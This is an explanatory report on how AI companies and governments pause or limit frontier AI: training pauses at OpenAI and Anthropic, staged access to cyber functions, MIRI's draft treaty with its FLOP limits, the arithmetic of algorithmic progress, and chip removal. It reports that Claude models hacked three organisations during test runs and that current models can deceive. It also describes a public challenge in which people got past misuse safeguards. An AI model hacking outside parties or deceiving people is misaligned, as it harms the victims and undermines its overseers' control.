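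A withheld release differs from a training pause because the model already exists. Unless the company also restricts internal use, its staff can keep using the model for research, which would widen the gap between private and public AI.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's first cutback also followed break-ins. On 30 July the company announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that this made Anthropic the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a temporary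 training pause over such attacks. The lower-risk environments presumably stayed in use.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he wanted time to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

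Anthropic has changed what its staff do in the meantime. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from expanding capabilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. These moves matter because, in Gan's model of a pause, redirecting research into safety produced most of the benefit. But smaller-scale internal research has continued, and Amodei concedes in a note to his essay that it will make up some of the lost time.

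Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His point has some merit. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, losing six weeks of work means losing as much progress as twelve weeks would have produced in 2025.

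The sharpest criticism comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, which points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The news was also not entirely new, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The blogger still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

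Along with the delay, Anthropic adopted a small version of the AI Futures Project's model-age rule. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work are exempt. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, and says the period could grow. The original proposal was for nine months, about twenty times as long, so for now the rule may be more useful as practice in deciding which research counts as capabilities work than as a way to slow that work.

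### Reducing a capability through staged access

Staged access means opening a model to users in steps, or giving most of them a version with certain functions blocked. It lets a company reduce what people can do with the model without withdrawing it.

OpenAI did both with Astra. By 1 September it had decided that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began offering Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI plans to widen that access through its Daybreak programme.

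An ordinary customer therefore got a strong general-purpose model with one hazardous skill mostly disabled. This restriction is far narrower than removing chips and costs the company much less. It also gives defenders a chance to find flaws before attackers do, which is why OpenAI says it wants such models in use.

Because the method leaves the capability in the weights, a thief who copied them could try to remove the restrictions, and the company can restore full access without any further training. The method also works only while the developer controls every copy, so nobody could apply it to a freely downloadable model such as GLM 5.3.

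OpenAI's stages also move towards wider access. A wind-down would reverse this by shrinking the group of approved users or blocking more functions. That is technically simple, but it takes away something customers already have. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions before the public had ever used them, so the episode is weak evidence of how customers would respond to losing functions they were using.

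Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches reports that the company is also delaying general release of some newer models until it has better misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests.

### Promises made in advance

Both companies had written policies on when they would stop, and the two policies fared differently in 2026.

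Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and the company committed not to go ahead without them. The commitments loosened over time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes one case from May 2025. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. It then released a model at the third level when the policy contained only broad thresholds for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

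In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change to the policy, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pledge with that condition would seldom require any of them to pause.

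Nine months later Anthropic delayed its flagship model anyway, while rivals were close behind. The company was more cautious than its policy required, which counts in its favour. But this also means the delay depends on what its managers think this winter, and they are free to end it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework worked better as an advance commitment. Since April 2025, it has required safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, regardless of plans for release. When Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI did not wait for proof before pausing the work that fell short of its new security standard. This is decent evidence that a threshold set in advance can lead a company to make a real cut, even at an awkward time. But this is only one case, and OpenAI's leadership could have rejected its advisers' recommendation.

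### Rules the companies propose for everyone

Both companies say they can't go much further alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

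He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He argued that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

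For the international step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still, and a general slowdown or pause the hardest.

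The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines American legislation. Companies would assess risks before training a model as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies, as they have begun to do at Anthropic. The law would also slow the use of AI to improve AI. Companies would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later models, and a regulator could extend the wait.

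The last element is pacing, and according to UA.News, Amodei considers two versions of it: limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities, or blocking models above certain capability levels until safety catches up. He prefers the second, with a regulator setting the levels. The AI Futures Project would start by limiting the share of compute used for capabilities.

OpenAI replied within hours. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

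OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, and this can change the result a lot. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total penalty of 600 (the sum of −ln pᵢ). If one splits the passage into 250 pieces and the other into 300, their perplexities are 11.0 and 7.4. A perplexity threshold would bind two companies equally only if both used the same text and divided it the same way.

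OpenAI's plan also has no enforcement. UA.News notes that it specifies no role for government and no penalty for a company that crosses a threshold early. Amodei, by contrast, wants a regulator with the power to block a release.

Others think both companies ask for too little. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate the agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

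### Duration, exemptions and conditions

| Cutback | What stopped | What continued | Length | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL pause | RL on the latest models intended for release | Other research, training and products | Two weeks | Over since August |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | One planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | Run started |
| OpenAI, September pause | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models | Safety and security work | No end date given | Apparently over |
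| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Sale of the earlier Astra | Open-ended | No release reported |
| Anthropic, August disclosures | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Presumably lower-risk training | Several weeks for the RL environments | RL pause over |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next flagship | Smaller-scale research; product releases | At least six weeks | In force until January or later |

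The training pauses whose length is known lasted weeks. Amodei wants an extra year or two for the whole industry, but his company's six-week delay is about a ninth of one year. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar complaint about OpenAI in August. He said keeping humans in charge would take more than a unilateral temporary pause, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports.

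The work that continues during a delay can shorten it further. Suppose a pretraining run would have taken 90 days and starts six weeks late. If the company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's does, it has about 12% more by the new start date. If its methods also improve threefold a year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the run needs about 12% less compute for the same result. The run would then take 71 days, so the company would recover 19 of the 42 days it lost. At the highest estimate, 60-fold a year, it would recover about 40 days. These figures probably overstate the recovery at Anthropic, which has moved researchers away from capabilities work, but they show why exempting small-scale research matters so much.

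Those exemptions are hard to avoid. OpenAI needed smaller runs to find out whether the largest one was safe, and a company can't improve a model's alignment without running models. The AI Futures Project's stopgap would allow no such work, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic allowed it and decided for themselves what qualified. Someone designing a pause who wants to keep the exemption could set an absolute limit on compute for exempt work, so that its use doesn't grow during the pause.

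The conditions for resuming were vaguer than the pauses themselves. OpenAI waited for more evidence of alignment and for confidence in its safeguards, and Anthropic is waiting until it is satisfied with its progress. An outsider couldn't check whether either condition had been met. Companies that set their own conditions don't always pause briefly, since OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after ordinary RL had resumed, and Anthropic has said it may extend its delay. But each company decides when to end its own pause, and it loses money for every extra week it waits.

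Embedded evaluators could improve on this fairly easily. Someone with an employee's access could confirm the day a training run starts and see which smaller experiments came before it. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns that such audits remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settle and publish their commitments. For Anthropic's January decision, that would mean publishing what progress on security and alignment the company requires before pretraining begins.

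## Setting the steps and the conditions for ending them

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to end a pause. Governments that agree to a reduction have to settle in advance how large each step is, what triggers the next one and what would end the limits. The most detailed attempt to set such terms is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would make one deep cut in the size of new training runs and keep it in place for decades if necessary.

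### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft sorts training runs by total FLOP. It bans runs above 10^24 and requires no permission for runs below 10^22. For a run between those limits, the developer must give the agreement's technical body access to all the code and data. The run may start only when American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. It may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must register it and house it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025.

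A tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues don't think states can stop people from running these models, because the weights of many are public, but they think states can prevent large modifications. The technical body could allow exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work it considers safe, such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology.

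The ban would reduce the scale of new training, since it allows less compute than DeepSeek-R1 and other existing models took. The largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the largest legal run would be at least 99% smaller. Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties that also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union each retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Unlike those treaties, which removed existing weapons, MIRI's draft leaves every existing model in use.

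The choice of 10^24 FLOP is partly a guess. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer can calculate FLOP before a run starts and only learns what a model can do after training it. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI chose a level below today's frontier, where a run costs around a million dollars. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train one with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. It is also gambling that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough.

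Someone worried mainly about jobs might want a lower cap, so that no new model ever outperforms the old ones. MIRI mainly aims to prevent superintelligence, and it recommends staying below the frontier only because it can't tell how far AI could safely advance beyond it.

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide ban on developing AI above a set level of compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

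### Six stages but a single cut

Scher and colleagues also describe six stages by which the world might reach their agreement and go beyond it. They call the stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they begin tracking chips.
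2. The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and notify each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power.
6. The world puts those solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely.

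The first three stages build trust and the ability to check compliance, and they leave training unrestricted. All the reductions happen in the fourth stage, after which the training limit stays at 10^24 FLOP until somebody changes it. The stages have no dates and no test for moving from one to the next. The early stages are a reasonable list of what a government would need before making reductions, but the plan has no schedule of successive reductions.

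### Why a fixed limit loosens

As AI methods improve, a limit of 10^24 FLOP becomes more generous every year. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a run of C₀ FLOP achieves what would have taken C₀ × g^t at the start. To stop the best permitted model from improving, governments would have to lower the limit along the path

C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

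The limit then falls from C₀ to some lower level C₁ after

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln g years.

Lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 is a hundredfold cut. If methods improve threefold a year, the limit has to fall that far in about 4.2 years. If they improve sixtyfold a year, it has to do so in about 1.1 years. The ban would then begin at the level below which the draft now requires no permission, leaving no band of monitored training.

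If governments left the limit at 10^24 FLOP instead, the reduction would wear off over the same period. The largest runs of early 2026 used about 100 times the permitted compute. With threefold yearly progress, a developer who obeyed the limit could match those models after about 4.2 years, and with sixtyfold progress after little more than one year. Some of that time would pass before the agreement took effect, which MIRI roughly assumes would happen one or two years after the draft. By then, threefold progress would already let a run of 10^24 FLOP match one that used three to nine times as much compute at the time of the draft.

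Everything therefore depends on g, and estimates of it vary widely. The standard one comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for pretraining fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found efficiency gains of about threefold a year. It tracked how quickly the price of a given benchmark score fell, using only open models to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecaster writing as Eli weighed several estimates and settled on about 6.3-fold a year.

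The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. This measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, so it is the relevant rate for governments that want to stop anyone from rebuilding today's frontier models with less compute.

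| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years for the limit to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 6.6 to 2.6 |
| Eli | about 6.3-fold | 2.5 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 |

Relying heavily on any row would be unwise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed almost certainly falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but says that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

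There is also reason to think progress would slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements in method help large training runs much more than small ones. Two of these could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If so, growing compute budgets produced much of what looked like steady invention, and a world that held runs to 10^24 FLOP might see a lower g than the historical record suggests. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation, so negotiators shouldn't count on a slowdown.

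Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A limit that officials adjusted once a year could be badly out of date within months of such a discovery.

This is why the draft bans both large runs and research into better methods. If governments want the halt to last 20 years without the limit falling below 10^22, then by the formula g can be at most 100^(1/20), or about 1.26. The research ban would have to keep methods from improving by more than about 26% a year, compared with about 200% on Ho and colleagues' estimate. A ban on new algorithms alone might not achieve that, because most of the progress may come from better data, according to Epoch AI. The draft also covers the selection and generation of training data, but officials would find it hard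 to distinguish ordinary data cleaning from forbidden research.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training runs and unregistered clusters work together. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sixteen of them working at half that rate would take about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the times fall to 7.3 days and two years. The shorter times apply because the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full.

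At the start, the owner of a small unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need two years to break the ban. MIRI notes that this would be an unprecedentedly long run, and somebody might notice it. This protection weakens as the limit falls. With the limit at 10^22, the same chips could complete a forbidden run in about a week.

To keep the two-year margin, governments would have to shrink the largest permitted unregistered cluster at the same rate as the training limit. The cluster limit would fall to a single H100 after about 2.5 years at threefold progress, or about eight months at sixtyfold progress. The monitoring threshold would have to fall too. If it stayed a hundred times below the ban, it would eventually reach 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can exceed in a day or two. Students and hobbyists would then need permission for ordinary experiments, which the draft aims to avoid.

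Inspectors would have difficulty well before that. Scher and colleagues expect them to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. Even on the first day, the draft relies more on small clusters being slow than on inspectors finding every one.

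The method stops working altogether once people can train a dangerous model on hardware they have at home. Barnett thinks limits on compute would likely become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip is enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. A falling limit can therefore gain a few years at the lower estimates of progress and perhaps less than one year at the highest, and a longer reduction requires slowing the progress itself.

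### Who may change the numbers

Someone must have the authority to lower the limits over time. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of an Executive Council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. Both must also agree to larger amendments. The council would call a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working, though Scher and colleagues suggest that this interval may prove too long.

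They present the consensus requirement as a protection against pressure to relax the rules. It does protect the written limit, but when methods are improving, leaving that limit unchanged also relaxes the rules, and a single veto can keep a cut from lasting. If China supported an emergency cut and the United States opposed it, the old limit would return after 30 days. If methods improved threefold each year, an unchanged limit would become 27 times more generous over the three years between review conferences.

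A better agreement would include the falling path, with a cautious value for g. The limit would then fall automatically unless both governments agreed to stop it, so the veto would favour restraint, as Scher and colleagues intend.

MIRI has already changed a default in this way for individual training runs. In an earlier version, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, a central agency had 30 days to respond to a developer's report of a planned run. If it neither replied nor asked for more time, the developer could go ahead. The council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote. In the November draft, silence no longer counts as approval, and a single council member can block an exception.

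### What should set off the next step

Governments could begin each new step on a fixed date, when tests show a certain level of capability, or when inspectors confirm that everyone has finished the previous step.

Dates are easy to check, and companies can plan around them. Scher and colleagues suggest a timetable for declaring data centres, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents due in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. That order would give inspectors the easiest sites first, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that delaying the smaller sites would also give states more opportunity to hide them.

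When a timetable fails, it is usually because it doesn't adjust to events. Suppose negotiators assume threefold progress a year and lower the training limit by a factor of nine over two years. If methods actually improve 16-fold a year, the best permitted model after two years will have the equivalent of 28 times as much compute behind it as the best one permitted at the start. Overestimating progress makes the limit too strict. A schedule built for sixtyfold progress a year would lower the limit to 10^22 after 1.1 years, which would be about 29 times lower than necessary if the true rate were threefold.

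Steps based on measured capability follow the hazard more closely, but a test can show that a model is dangerous only after the model exists. Governments also have to agree on which result should count. The *Issue Brief* from Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as specific abilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk unless its developer takes precautions. It describes thresholds based directly on risk as harder to set, because there is little historical data and AI may fail in new ways. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts, describes it as unclear which thresholds are right and how to set them.

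The measurements are also noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, found that with training compute held constant, models improved by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. If a treaty tightened its limits after a gain of half a unit, the next step could come anywhere from four months to five years later, depending on which models officials compared.

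In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to learn about progress by testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. But those training runs can use only approved methods, and someone who had secretly found a better method would be unlikely to submit it. The tests could therefore show very little progress even as secret improvements made the compute limit looser in effect.

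Starting each step only after the previous one is verified complete protects each side from cheating, because neither gives up more until inspectors have seen the other's last cut. This suits rivals who distrust each other. When it fails, it is usually because a government that likes the present level delays the next step by disputing an inspection or leaving one site unfinished. Training methods keep improving during the delay, so a fixed training limit allows more effective compute. After a six-month dispute, it allows 1.7 times as much if methods improve threefold a year, and 7.7 times as much if they improve sixtyfold.

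The draft partly addresses stalling. Chip factories that inspectors can't track have to stop production until inspectors can track them, and chips whose use inspectors can't verify have to stay switched off, so a party that stalls loses money.

These triggers work best for different parts of a wind-down. The training limit should fall on set dates, because a limit left unchanged becomes less restrictive over time. Cuts that would leave one side exposed if the other cheated, such as removing chips, should wait until the previous step is verified as complete. Test results are most useful as a reason to speed up, because a surprising result can justify an emergency cut even if the tests are too noisy to use for setting the ordinary pace.

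### Conditions for ending the limits

Most proposals cover how restrictions begin in far more detail than how they end. In a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed on to a compute limit like MIRI's, and considers what should allow them to raise it.

Older treaties offer little to copy. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found none that specified what had to be achieved for it to end. Their exit provisions mainly deal with states that want to leave before the goal has been met.

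Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria, in order of importance: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition is met only when the risk has fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. The condition should also leave states enough sovereignty that they don't prefer to cheat. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used something similar. The ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from AI. The ratings on the first three criteria are below.

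| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | The limits may outlast the danger |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | Developers prepare for the expiry date |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | Low | High | States dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone causes incidents to keep the limits in place |
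| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | One essential member can block it |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Governments and experts disagree about what is enough |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not rated | Not rated | High | The parties may not accept them |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate. Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. A council of experts could decide when there had been enough progress, but its answer would depend on the question it was given. If governments asked it to estimate the chance of catastrophe over 25 years, they might reject how it weighed unemployment against human extinction. A narrower question would leave less room for such disagreement. For example, the council could check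 whether researchers can explain a strong model's outputs in terms of a complete set of understandable concepts, or prove mathematically that a class of AI systems stays within safe bounds. Finke doesn't regard any of these tests as sufficient alone.

AI-related incidents can be tracked, and one database counted 370 in 2025. But if current models cause little harm while the limits are in force, that is only weak evidence that the stronger models that follow would be safe.

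Finke's recommendation combines several of the options. The limits would apply for five years. During that time, the signatories would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the signatories couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

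Finke's proposal is modeled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would set the limits first and use research to decide when to lift them.

A fixed compute limit would become much less effective over five years, though. At threefold yearly progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the period would match one of about 2.4×10^26 at the start, and the largest runs had probably only passed 10^26 by early 2026. At 16-fold yearly progress, it would match a run about a million times its size. Finke accepts that a compute limit won't stop AI from improving. The plan therefore needs a falling limit or strict controls on research. Otherwise, the models that the new organisation was supposed to consider may exist before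 it finishes its work.

Governments should use the same arithmetic when they relax the limit. If they have been lowering it to offset better methods, the smallest relaxation is to stop lowering it. Raising it has a much larger effect than the increase alone suggests, because better methods multiply that increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, so with threefold yearly progress in methods, the effective compute behind the best models has grown about 15-fold a year. If governments tripled the limit each year while methods improved as fast as before, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. Measured in doublings, that is about 80% of the pace the agreement was meant to prevent.

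### Agreeing to stop without knowing when to resume

Some people argue against starting because nobody can yet say what evidence would show that it's safe to resume, so a government that signs may be agreeing to a permanent ban. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues mention several conditions: a field of alignment research with a record of success over many years, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. These don't settle the matter, because none has a numerical threshold and companies and governments could argue about each of them indefinitely. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

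A halt might even delay the evidence. Amodei argued that researchers need capable models to study the dangers of stronger ones, and the limits would prevent them from training any. This part of the objection is weaker under MIRI's draft, which would keep existing models available and let the technical body approve larger runs for safety tests. But if the hardest problems appear only in models well beyond the current frontier, researchers working under the limits wouldn't see them.

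Proponents reply that governments don't have to decide now what would end the restrictions. The people making that decision in five years will know more about AI safety than today's negotiators, and the Vienna Convention shows that states can commit to a process before they know its result. Continuing AI development also means acting under uncertainty, because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

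Governments can also define failure before they agree on what would count as success. Finke describes a 2025 test of defences against misuse. Hired testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty could require a model to pass a similar public challenge before anyone raised the limit. Failing would be a clear reason to wait, although passing wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

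This seems a good answer to the claim that an agreement needs a complete exit test on the day it begins, but it doesn't settle what happens if the parties still disagree when the time comes. Finke's plan ends the agreement unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wants to resume can wait for it to expire. Under MIRI's draft, the limits continue until both council members agree to lift them, so either government can keep them in place forever. MIRI's default is safer if a mistaken restart could be irreversible, but Finke's is easier to sign, which is one reason Finke gives sovereignty so much weight. A possible compromise is to renew the limits automatically every two years unless both sides vote to end them, while keeping the right to withdraw for a state that can't accept another renewal.

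## Taking chips out of service

A limit on training runs leaves the chips in place. To reduce the number of chips, governments would have to count them, move small clusters into registered sites, stop or change new production, and then convert, store, switch off or destroy the rest. The order matters because nobody can confirm that a tenth of the chips is gone without knowing how many there were, and factories that kept running would soon replace whatever inspectors removed.

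### Counting the chips and moving the small clusters

Inspectors can ask chipmakers how many chips they sold and owners how many they hold, and the difference is the number still to be found. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, expects inspectors to rely heavily on paper trails. As he explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an American business that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports the purchase because it would otherwise lose a large tax saving. At 2025 prices, $10 million bought about 320 H100-equivalents, so tax records should reveal nearly any American cluster big enough for frontier training, though they help much less with smuggled chips.

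A chip census would have to be very accurate to rule out a forbidden training run. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of a paper that covers hidden compute, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as such a run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Active concealment could raise that threshold. The world had around 30 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, so a census that found 99% of them would still miss 300,000, enough for thirty clusters of 10,000. Inspectors would therefore also have to search for clusters, for instance by their power use. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 11 megawatts.

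MIRI's draft would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, which fit in a van. Moving all the clusters would be difficult because they have so many owners, probably including many universities and small firms. Most could go on using their machines over the internet, as cloud customers already do, and the rest would want compensation.

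Consolidation makes chips easier to monitor, but a government that decided to break the agreement would already have them assembled in large buildings with plenty of power. This risk is one argument for letting each side destroy the other's data centres if the agreement collapses.

### Stopping production

Continued chip production would weaken even a pause that everyone obeyed. Gan discusses Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, but in Gan's analysis compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. If the stock of compute grew 2.6-fold a year for all five years, which is probably too fast for the 2030s, it would end up 119 times as large. A country that hid 1% of its chips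 at the end would have more compute in secret than it had in total at the start.

Chipmaking is easier to stop than most industries because it depends on few suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Three Berkeley professors write in Mint that each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that only the German firm Zeiss supplies its mirrors. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that officials can trace sales of $400 million machines far more easily than sales of $40,000 chips. Anyone building such machines in secret would first have to develop advanced optics and lasers.

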